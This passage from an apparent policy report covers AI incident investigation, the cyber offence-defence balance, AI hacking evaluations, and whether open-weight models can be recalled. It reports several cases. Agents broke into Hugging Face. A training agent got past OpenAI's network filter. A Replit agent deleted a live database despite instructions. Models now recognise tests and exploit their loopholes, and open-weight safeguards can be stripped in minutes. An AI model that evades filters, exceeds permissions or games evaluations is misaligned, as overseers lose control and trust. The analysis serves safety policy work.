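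Outside investigators also need access, and so far they have had little beyond METR's short visit to OpenAI. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that, according to state officials, the Hugging Face break-in fell below California's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules don't require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn.

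GovAI, a research organisation, recommends compulsory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It also wants laws to specify what data developers must keep. An investigator can't reconstruct a run if the company has deleted the records. In 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed a permanent agency for such investigations, much as aviation has. It could compare incidents across companies, which a team invited by one company for a week cannot do.

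### Trials and tests

Progress in AI can distort a comparison of incidents before and after a rule. Randomised trials avoid this problem. A company could apply a new safeguard to a randomly chosen half of its agents' runs and compare them with the other half, which would use the same model in the same month.

At the incident rate in Anthropic's tests, detecting a 50% reduction would take about 1.1 million protected runs and as many unprotected ones. That is practical for a large developer. OpenAI's monitoring system reviews tens of millions of its coding agents' runs, according to *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*. But the company would have to keep the unprotected runs away from real targets, which it has already failed to do once.

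Trials on people are slower, and the models tested in the laboratory trial with novices are already out of date. That trial still gave a better answer than counting biological attacks could, because there have been so few.

Testing an AI model before release is like crash-testing a car with dummies, except that AI models can increasingly tell a test from real use. Bengio and colleagues add that models now exploit loopholes in tests more often. The rule of three therefore fails, because 70,000 clean runs are weak evidence of how a model will behave after release if it behaved well only because it recognised a test.

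A test can also leave out a whole kind of failure. InjecAgent, a widely known security test for agents, has 1,054 cases, and in every one an attacker plants instructions for the agent to find. Kumar and colleagues compared it with their registry, which contains 92 failures that no attacker had triggered. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions not to change anything. Testers can learn what they have missed from one such incident, even if nobody knows how common it is.

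### Causes that outlast a model

People who still expect to learn from incidents can reply that AI models change faster than the causes of their failures do. The history of computer worms supports this view. The Morris worm of 1988 got into some machines by sending a program more data than it had room for, so that the excess overwrote other parts of the computer's memory. Code Red in 2001 and Blaster in 2003 exploited the same kind of flaw in different software. Programmers who had taken the lesson of 1988 seriously would have been safer from both later worms.

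Some causes of the 2026 incidents look similarly durable. One of the models in OpenAI's six reports used access keys left exposed in public code. In another case, agents that were supposed to share a spreadsheet internally put it on a public website because OpenAI had set up their file access incorrectly. Anthropic's models reached real companies because of a configuration error. None of these mistakes depends on a particular model, so a company that corrects them should be safer with the next model too.

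How long a correction lasts depends on its type. No model, however capable, can use a key that its owner has cancelled, but a more capable model may find a way past a filter or a set of permissions. In September OpenAI said it had turned off live internet access during training. Days later, an agent in training got past the company's network filter, which led to the September pause.

Developers can check whether old corrections still work by recreating past incidents for each new model in a sealed copy of the original setting. The most famous incidents may be the least useful for this, because a model trained on news reports about Hugging Face could recognise the test.

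## Whether defence gets cheaper as fast as attack

Cancelling a leaked access key stops every model from using it, but noticing the leak first takes time and money. A defender who knows how to stop an attack may therefore still be unable to afford to do so. The *offence-defence balance*, an idea from the study of war, compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to prevent it. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines it as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an invader needs $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defences, the ratio is 3 to 1.

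With computer worms, defence became cheap because a software company could write one repair and send it to millions of machines. AI lowers costs for both attack and defence, but *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows why equal savings may not cancel out. If a country can afford a wall along only half its border, an invader can go round it. Doubling the spending closes the gap, which makes the wall far more than twice as useful. The paper's historical example is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany bypassed in 1940. France had not extended them along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost.

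### Ten flaws and two searchers

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to software flaws that the maker doesn't know about. In their simplest model, a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds and repairs *D*, each searching at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed:

usable flaws = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

If the program has ten flaws and both sides search equally hard, the results are:

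| Flaws each side finds | Chance that the defender missed a given flaw | Usable flaws, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

In this model, extra effort helps the attacker at first, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. Once each side finds more than half of them, the defender has already repaired most of the flaws the attacker finds. In 2005 the computer scientist Eric Rescorla argued that defenders gain little by looking for flaws because attackers seldom find the same ones. His argument holds in this model only for small searches.

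Better tools have the same effect as extra effort, so AI could favour attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the short-term effect of automation was unclear, partly because automated tools might lead both sides to find the same flaws, which would help defenders.

The later, defensive phase depends on some strong assumptions. Both sides have to keep improving, since an attacker who finds eight flaws while the defender finds two has 6.4 usable flaws on average. Programmers also have to add flaws more slowly than defenders remove them. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the same pattern might hold for defence against drone swarms but probably not for missile defence. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists nine arguments that hacking favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and concludes that no single answer covers how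 AI will change all of them.

### Why nobody bothered to attack most firms

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that a shortage of skilled people limited hacking, since weak targets were always plentiful. An attacker had to choose a victim, find a way in and adapt to an unfamiliar network. People with these skills could often earn a good living legally, and the police caught some of those who turned to crime. The remaining attackers concentrated on the most profitable victims, so a badly protected firm could go years without trouble.

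*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) describes AI as replacing economies of skill with economies of scale. Attackers can buy more computing instead of recruiting more experts. A 2026 campaign against PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, shows what this can look like. According to *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026), the attacker used hundreds of AI agents, broke into the first real system in under four hours and compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries.

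A simple calculation shows how cheaper attacks expose more victims. An attack pays when

probability of success × value to the attacker > cost of the attack

An attack that costs $10,000 and succeeds 1 per cent of the time is profitable on average only if the target is worth more than $1 million. If AI cuts the cost to $100, that threshold falls to $10,000. Defenders would have to cut the success rate a hundredfold to restore the old threshold.

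| Cost of an attack | Chance of success | Target must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1% | $1 million |
| $100 | 1% | $10,000 |
| $100 | 0.1% | $100,000 |
| $100 | 0.01% | $1 million |

Some defenders need less than the full hundredfold improvement. A dental practice that would pay a $50,000 ransom has to cut the attack's success rate fivefold, to below 0.2 per cent. It can also make itself a less valuable target by keeping good backups. If it would then never pay more than $10,000, the attack stops being worthwhile even at the old success rate.

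These costs are invented, but a large fall is plausible. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) assumes rates of $100 to $250 an hour for security experts. At those rates, the 20 hours of expert work in AISI's simulated network attack would cost $2,000 to $5,000. A run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85 but got only partway through. According to The Decoder, a run with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19.

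Other parts of an attack won't get easier as fast. A criminal still has to collect a ransom, launder the money and avoid arrest. Many attackers also don't need to find software flaws, and making flaws easier to find changes little for those who can already buy a password. Pesoli and colleagues cite data from the telecoms company Verizon in which 20 per cent of breaches began with a software flaw and 22 per cent with stolen or misused login details.

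### Three in ten, then six in ten

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of AISI's simulated network attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10.

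With only ten attempts, the apparent doubling of the success rate could easily be due to chance. AISI's second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, provides better evidence of progress. No model had completed it before the newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were completing nearly all of the company-network attack, according to The Decoder.

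AISI also measures the length of hacking tasks that models can do with 80 per cent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks every time, so AISI needs harder tasks.

Spending more on computing can partly make up for a weaker model. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The models got further through the attacks when AISI let them use more computing, and AISI found no point at which this stopped helping.

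These simulations have no active defenders, give the model access to the network at the start, and don't penalise it for setting off alarms. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems. In outside tests, GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, which is reassuring for a large bank but not for a firm with a small, weakly defended network.

### Claude and the Firefox flaws

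The same skills help defenders. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity. Anthropic says those 14 equal almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in 2025. According to Anthropic, Mozilla then sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users in Firefox 148. Mythos Preview later found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, 180 of them high severity.

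Opus 4.6 was much worse at using flaws than at finding them. Several hundred attempts to turn flaws into working attacks cost about $4,000 and produced only two crude attacks, which worked in a test version with some protections removed. At that point the model was probably more useful to Mozilla than to criminals. That advantage may not have lasted, because by October the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox repairs into working attacks.

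Smaller trials have also gone well. AISI had several models look for weaknesses in its own systems, and all of them found problems worth fixing. The UK government is trying out frontier models for defending public services, but cautions that high benchmark scores don't necessarily carry over to real use.

Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview, extends this work to other software. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes the project as a testing alliance with rival AI laboratories and other companies. The ten-flaw model shows why a head start matters. When an attacker gets an AI model that can find eight of the flaws, the attacker has 1.6 usable flaws on average if defenders have already repaired eight, and 6.4 if they have repaired only two.

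### From a report to a repair

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. Pesoli and colleagues divide the cost of defence into producing a report, checking it, showing how serious the flaw is, preparing a repair, and reviewing and releasing it. AI has made reports much cheaper. In one Mythos Preview project, a thousand runs cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, which works out to perhaps $400 to $800 per finding. The human work of reviewing and releasing repairs hasn't become cheaper at the same rate.

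Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports to get those first 22 security flaws, or about five reports per flaw. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking all of them would cost $5,600 to $56,000 if each took an expert half an hour to two hours. That could easily exceed the cost of running the model. Some of the other 90 reports were also useful. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs, most of which weren't security flaws.

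Mozilla can pay people to do this, but volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and they may have to check AI-written reports in their spare time. If most reports are poor, making flaws cheaper to find could even slow the repair of serious ones.

Cosandal and colleagues show how the bottleneck might move by modelling repairs as a queue. The defender discovers each flaw after some delay, and the flaw then waits its turn to be repaired. Meanwhile, more attackers learn to use any flaw that remains open. The average number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if the defender's discovery rate and the repair capacity left over after keeping up with new flaws both exceed the rate at which the number of attackers grows.

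They then assume that AI doubles the rates at which defenders find and repair flaws, and the rate at which each flaw attracts attackers. New flaws still appear as often as before, and attackers still take as long to use a flaw and move on.

| Rate | Before | After both sides double |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in attackers (arrivals minus departures) | 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55 |
| Discovery by the defender | 0.25 | 0.50 |
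| Spare repair capacity (repairs minus new flaws) | 1.00 − 0.80 = 0.20 | 2.00 − 0.80 = 1.20 |
| Average attacks per flaw | 34 | No finite average |

Before the change, repair is slower than discovery but still outpaces the attackers. Afterwards, the defender has plenty of repair capacity, but discovery is too slow. To keep up with a doubling by the attackers, the defender would have to discover flaws more than 2.2 times as fast as before.

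There is no finite average because a few flaws stay open for so long, while attackers keep multiplying, that they push the average up without limit. This doesn't mean that attackers exploit every flaw endlessly. When Cosandal and colleagues instead assume that attackers gradually lose interest, the average stays finite. They also chose the rates for illustration rather than measuring them. On the other hand, their example may be too favourable to defenders, because AI-written software could add new flaws. If new flaws doubled too, spare repair capacity would be only 0.40, so repair would also be too slow.

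They advise dividing a fixed budget so that discovery and spare repair capacity are equal. Mozilla's experience suggests that an organisation with a good AI model should now spend more on repair. An organisation that rarely looks for flaws would probably gain more from looking for them.

Repair can also mean cleaning up after a break-in. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) finds that a faster response can shorten a break-in without making it less likely. A quick response helps a hospital get its computers working again, but it does less for patients whose records the thief has already copied.

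Majumdar and Chavan also distinguish the least a defender could spend to deter an attack from the amount that is best for the defender to spend. For example, if the dental practice faces one attack a year with a 1 per cent chance of losing $50,000, its average loss is $500 a year. It wouldn't spend $5,000 a year to deter attackers, even if that also protected patients from losses of their own.

### When bug-finding tools helped defenders

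The freely available bug-finding tools that Kapoor and Narayanan cite as a precedent are also their best evidence that defenders can keep up. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they say the cyberdefence industry paid for much of the work on these tools, and they ask whether language models need exceptional restrictions if societies coped with the earlier tools without any.

Defenders still have better access to their own code than attackers do, which is what made these tools so useful to them. According to Murphy and Stone, Google has used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, in time to fix it before release.

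But the precedent also depended on flaws being harder to use than to find. The older tools could make a program crash, but an attacker still needed rare expertise to turn the crash into a reliable attack. In 2024, after years of automated testing, one broker was still offering $5 million to $7 million for a way to break into an iPhone. AI models can increasingly do some of that expert work too, so the precedent is weaker than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest. It still has some value, because the attacker's extra skill doesn't matter if a defender repairs the flaw first.

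Bono gives another reason for caution. Attackers can aim their AI at whatever defences a company has installed and change tactics at once, while the company has to make sure that each repair won't break something its customers depend on. The company can use AI to attack its own systems and find weaknesses before attackers do, but Bono thinks this only reduces the disadvantage.

### Hospitals, schools and small firms

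Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for organizations that use old software, employ few security staff and are slow to install security updates. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. In the same survey, 40 per cent had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password, and 19 per cent had trained any staff in security in the previous year.

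Such firms often increase their spending only after an attack. Until then they get none of the benefits of Garfinkel and Dafoe's later phase. If a defender doesn't look for flaws or install fixes, an attacker can use every flaw they find, however good defensive AI has become elsewhere.

A hospital may also have good reason to install updates slowly, because an update that stops a medical device from working could injure a patient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, notes that there is no standard way to check the quality of AI security tools. This makes the tools hard to adopt where reliability is essential, whereas a criminal can use a tool that usually fails.

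Stronger organisations can protect weaker ones. A school whose browser updates itself benefits from Mozilla's work without employing a security engineer, and firms that use large cloud services benefit from the providers' defences. Murphy and Stone accept this but note that many customers also run their own software, which they have to maintain. Moving to centrally maintained services may help these organisations more than buying an AI bug-finder whose reports they don't have time to read. But it would also make more of them depend on the same few suppliers, so a single flaw could expose them all.

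When one firm improves its security, attackers may choose another firm instead, so the total number of attacks doesn't always fall. Sharing information about an attack can help everyone recognise the next one. Bono therefore suspects that organisations spend too much on private defence and too little on shared warnings, although he hasn't derived this formally from his model. The schools and small firms that spend hardly anything on defence aren't overspending, but they might gain most from warnings that others had paid for.

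### Vaccines take longer than software updates

Companies can copy a working software repair almost for free because it is information, but a medical defence needs trials, factories and people to deliver it. In January 2020 Moderna chose the genetic sequence for its COVID-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome, so an AI model that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only those few days. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December, and most of the world's population had to wait until 2021 or later for any COVID-19 vaccine.

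Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker model. The leading companies' better models may therefore be less useful against biological weapons than in software security, where they can help defenders stay ahead.

AI probably lowers the cost of a biological attack less than it lowers the cost of hacking, because biological attackers still need materials, equipment and practical skill. But they can spend years preparing before anyone notices, whereas vaccine developers usually can't start until they know which disease they are fighting. If the first sign of an attack is an outbreak, people fall ill while the vaccine is still being developed.

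Governments can avoid some of that delay with defences that don't depend on knowing the disease. Stockpiling a vaccine for every possible pathogen would be impractical, but good masks and air filters work against many airborne ones, including those nobody has identified. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, masks and filters block many routes of attack at once. Installing filters in a country's hospitals, schools and offices could still take years, so they would help only if the work started well before an outbreak.

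## Whether a released AI model can be withdrawn

When a defence would take years to build, recalling the dangerous product may be quicker, and carmakers do this routinely. After Takata airbags began exploding and throwing metal fragments at drivers, American regulators had about 67 million of them recalled. The recall took years and some owners never brought their cars in, but each replacement reduced the number of potentially lethal airbags in use.

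Guns are harder to recover because many owners want to keep them. After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996, Australia banned many rifles and shotguns and bought back about 650,000 guns. Stolen explosives are a more limited problem because each stick of dynamite can be used only once.

A partial recall of physical objects is still useful. If a government recovers 99 per cent of banned guns, only 1 per cent remain in circulation. Deleting 99 per cent of the copies of a computer file does not have the same lasting effect, because anyone with a remaining copy can replace all the others in an afternoon.

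### Encryption code and leaked malware

In the 1990s the United States tried to limit the spread of encryption software by classing strong encryption as a munition. It generally let companies export only products with 40-bit keys, which were short enough to guess. In 1995 a French researcher found one of these keys in eight days, using about 120 workstations.

US export controls didn't stop strong encryption from leaving the country. Phil Zimmermann's program for encrypting email, PGP, reached foreign users soon after its release in 1991. Printed books were exempt from the export rules, so MIT Press published the program's code as a book in 1995. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned a newer version from more than 6,000 printed pages. The government relaxed most of the controls in 2000.

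The weak encryption was hard to withdraw too. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that attackers could trick some browsers into using them.

Few people now regret that these controls failed, because strong encryption did far more good than harm. That is a reason to doubt controls on published software, but it doesn't show that the next technology nobody can withdraw will do as little harm.

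Leaked malware is a less reassuring precedent. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an attack tool developed by the US National Security Agency. Criminals and a foreign state used it within weeks, and one of the worms built with it, WannaCry, disrupted British hospitals. Nobody could recall the tool, but defenders could make the copies useless without finding them, because it relied on a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in March. Each computer that received the update was safe from it.

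### Copying a model

A model's weights are a file of numbers, so they are as easy to copy as encryption code or malware, and every copy works exactly as well as the original. A model also has many uses, so no single repair can make its copies useless the way Microsoft's update did for EternalBlue.

In the first famous case, the public release was accidental. In February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, officials and members of civil society. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that someone soon posted the files on the message board 4chan as a torrent. People who download a torrent share pieces of it with one another, so there is no central server to shut down.

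Meta trained the largest version of its LLaMA model for about three weeks on some 2,000 leading chips. The leaked files totaled roughly 220 gigabytes, which takes about half an hour to copy over a fast connection. Within weeks, Stanford researchers had turned the smallest version into a working chatbot for less than $600.

In March 2023, Meta tried to get copies of its leaked LLaMA model removed by sending the code-sharing site GitHub a copyright complaint about one repository. GitHub applied the complaint to the whole network of 403 related repositories (Meta, 2023), but it had no control over the torrent that was distributing the model. Little documented harm followed, and in July Meta itself published the next version.

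In 2024, Microsoft researchers released a model called WizardLM 2, then deleted it within hours because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and put it back online.

A developer can withdraw a *hosted* model, which runs only on computers the developer controls. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and complying meant disabling both models for every customer. Anthropic announced the shutdown the same day, though it disputed the reasons for the order. Such a withdrawal can also be reversed. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back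 online after a two-week government standoff* that access to Fable 5 was restored.

### Ten minutes to remove a safeguard

People who hold a model's weights can change them as well as copy them. In May 2026 the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the newspaper's report in The Irish Times, states that the altered model answered questions the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. The Financial Times and the safety group Alice also tested an altered version of Google's Gemma 3, which wrote code for stealing credit card details.

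These tests show that the models would answer, but they don't show that the answers would help a criminal do something new. Toxicology textbooks also give lethal doses, and Llama 3.3 was well behind the most capable models by 2026. But the same weakness seems to affect newer models. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers tested 21 popular open-weight models and found that all their safeguards could be defeated.

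Only one person has to alter a model for others to be able to download the altered version. The creator of the software the Financial Times used said that people had made more than 3,500 altered models with it and downloaded them 13 million times. Those are his own figures, and downloads don't show how many people used the models or why. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a search term for models altered this way.

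Safety improvements don't spread as reliably. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a released model can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch. Computer owners install security updates because the updates protect them, but someone using a model for fraud has no reason to install a version that refuses to help.

### Releasing now or waiting a year

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out how irreversibility should affect a decision, using the choice between preserving a redwood forest and logging it. If people may later learn more about the forest's value, preserving it has an extra benefit, because they can still log it next year but can't undo the logging. This holds even for someone who is indifferent to risk.

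The same reasoning applies to publishing a model. Suppose a release brings 10 units of benefit a year for ten years, but there is a 10 per cent chance that it also does 50 units of harm a year. Suppose too that waiting a year would show for certain whether the model is harmful.

| Choice | Total if harmless (90% chance) | Total if harmful (10% chance) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no possibility of recall | 100 | −400 | 50 |
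| Wait a year, then release only if harmless | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| Release now, and recall after a year if harmful | 100 | −40 | 86 |

Releasing the model now is slightly better than waiting if it can be recalled, but much worse if it can't, even though release without recall still has a positive value on average. The ability to recall the model is therefore worth 36 units.

If the chance of harm is below about 2.4 per cent, releasing now is better even if the model can't be recalled, because by waiting the developer would give up a year of benefits to avoid a small risk. Most models are probably below that threshold, since they can't do anything very dangerous.

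The case for waiting also depends on learning something in the meantime. A year in which nobody learns anything reduces the value from 50 to 45. But the evidence doesn't have to be conclusive. If tests never flag a harmless model as harmful, they need only about a 14 per cent chance of detecting a harmful one for the wait to be worthwhile.

A developer could also host the model for a year and publish the weights only if nothing goes wrong. In this example, that option is also worth 86 units if hosting provides the full benefits and reveals any harm. In practice, hosting might not reveal harm that appears only after someone removes the safeguards, so testers would have to try removing them before publication.

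### Old models, large models and cooperative hosts

Nobody can recall published weights the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5, but the dangers of a release may still shrink with time. The simplest reason is that models become obsolete. If both the benefits and the harm last only two years, releasing now is worth 10 units and waiting is worth 9, but waiting is better if they last more than two years and three months.

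A model's potential for harm can outlast its benefits, however. Businesses will abandon a model when a better one appears, but its capabilities remain. An old model that is good at hacking becomes less dangerous as people repair the flaws it can find. One that could help someone make a biological weapon might stay dangerous for decades, because people's vulnerability to disease isn't repaired the way software flaws are. If the benefits lasted two years and the possible harm ten, releasing now would be worth −30 units.

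Another developer may also release an equally capable model soon afterwards. Open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so one company's decision to wait may not prevent much harm. This is a good argument for a single developer to release, but it fails if all the developers could agree to wait, because it depends on the others releasing.

Hardware stops many casual users from running the largest models, but only until smaller models can do the same things. One version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a typical server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Users can compress the weights to fit, or rent a bigger machine from a company that might check who they are.

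Websites that host models can remove copies, as GitHub did in 2023. That makes a dangerous version harder to find, which matters if most people looking for it have little skill or patience. But Meta's complaint relied on the fact that it had never allowed the public to share LLaMA, and a developer that publishes a model under a permissive licence has given that permission. GitHub also told the Financial Times that it doesn't ban code merely because someone could use it to develop malware, since such code can help security researchers.

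Removing a model can even make matters worse. Suppose all the hosts in the example remove a harmful model after a year, so honest users lose it while criminals keep their copies. The average value of releasing the model then falls from 50 units to 41. Removal would have to prevent about 89 per cent of the later harm for releasing now to be worth as much as waiting.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, members of the US Congress introduced a bill to require a "kill switch" for AI models. A company could build one for a model it hosts, but anyone who downloads a model's weights would control the switch on their own copy.

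### Safeguards meant to survive alteration

Most developers first train a model on a large body of text, then train it further to refuse dangerous requests. This further training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model's weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried keeping that knowledge out from the start.

The researchers built a filter to remove biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. A quick search first picked out documents containing at least two terms from a list, and in some versions a small AI model then selected which of these to remove. The strictest version removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training stage. Even with the second step, filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

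They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and attacked them with further training on the forbidden subject. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models still resisted substantially after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text, and filtering didn't noticeably weaken their other abilities.

This is the most encouraging evidence that a safeguard can keep working after a model is released, but it is limited. The models were small and far from the frontier, and the main measure was a multiple-choice test of related knowledge, which is a poor guide to how much practical help a model could give with a weapon. A filtered model could also use dangerous information that someone supplied, for example through a search tool. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined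 supplied information with further training.

Filtering is also less promising for hacking. Finding a flaw in a program requires much the same understanding as writing the program, so a developer could hardly remove one skill without damaging the other. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that a model without dangerous knowledge might also fail to recognise malicious requests.

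Filtering could change the release decision by making harm less likely. In the example, a developer could reasonably publish without waiting only if filtering cut the chance of harm from 10 per cent to below 2.4 per cent.

### The case for open weights

The argument over open weights intensified in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the model came close to the leading American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories.

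On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter against restrictions. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories. CBS News later counted more than 70, and Willison (2026) reports 235 by 2 August in *Open letters about AI development*. Many of the signatories would profit from wider use of open models. For instance, Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, and Microsoft rents out computers.

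The letter's signatories accept that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they argue that the benefits are worth it. A university or small firm can adapt a good model without paying to train one, and competition keeps prices down. Customers can keep their data on their own machines and aren't tied to one supplier. The signatories also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and they share Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about relying on a few models.

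Some users see an advantage in the fact that nobody can withdraw the weights. Noqta reports that the security researcher Niels Provos made this argument three days after Fable 5 went offline, pointing out that no political order can revoke a model people already have. His argument would have mattered to a hospital that had built its software around Fable 5. Governments with a power of recall could do harm by using it mistakenly, but in the example they would have to recall about 44 per cent of harmless models before the power did more harm than good.

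The best practical evidence for open weights comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company's staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the agents that had broken in. They first tried leading hosted models, but the records were full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own computers. They finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, and none of the stolen login details left the company.

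Hugging Face says this isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advises defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. Hosted models could also have done the job if their developers had a quick way to approve genuine investigators. Until such arrangements work at short notice, a model the defender controls is valuable. But GLM-5.2 was already public, so its usefulness is weak evidence about whether to publish a much more capable model.

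Amodei, whose company sells access to closed models, replied to the letter in a 27 July post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open weights, and that models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He also argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models wouldn't stop criminals from using them.

The letter's signatories think wide access helps defenders find and fix weaknesses, while Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more than defenders, especially in biology, where a defence can take years. Both may be right about different fields. Hugging Face's experience supports the signatories' view on hacking, but there is no comparable case in biology.

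Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. In the release example, a three-month test that revealed the truth would be worth almost 88 units, slightly more than a release the developer could recall. Real tests are less reliable. Amodei also accepts that mandatory testing would work only if it were global and included China. He mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on "modular training", which might make open-weight models safer.

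The programmer who blogs as antirez thinks Amodei is worried about the wrong thing. He calls open weights the mildest of AI's risks, because he expects the first serious accident will probably happen inside a leading laboratory while its staff are testing a new model. The attack on Hugging Face happened in much that way. But OpenAI could stop its own agents once it knew what they were doing, and it could not have done that with a model whose weights it had published.

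## Whether the worst single incident is survivable

A dangerous technology that nobody can withdraw may still be tolerable if society can survive the worst anyone does with it, because people can then see what went wrong and do better next time. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known case for handling risky technology this way, and he defended it four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

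*Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter to *American Scientist*, objected to the demand that inventors guarantee safety in advance. If people may only do things whose results they already know, they can't do anything new, and the steam engine would never have passed such a test. First models are rarely reliable, but they improve with experience. Refusing to try something also carries risks, because people go on living with whatever dangers it might have reduced.

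Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) turned this into a theory. He contrasted resilience with *anticipation*, which means preventing dangers before they appear. He thought resilience was usually better, except when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it.

Wildavsky's theory relies on errors being small. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990) quotes his advice to sample the unknown "in small doses" and his rule that the whole stays stable only if its parts take risks. For example, one bank can fail and other banks can learn from it. Wildavsky also accepted that backups protect a system only if they don't all fail together. Trial and error therefore works only if some parts of the system survive an error, and some of those are unharmed enough to help the rest.

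### The worst incidents so far

Most earlier technologies met this condition easily.

| Technology | One of its worst single incidents | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Firearms | Attack by a lone gunman on the island of Utøya, Norway, 2011 | 69 deaths |
| Cars | Crash into spectators at the Le Mans race, France, 1955 | More than 80 deaths |
| Explosives | Explosion of a munitions ship in Halifax, Canada, 1917 | About 1,800 deaths |
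| Computer worms | NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion |

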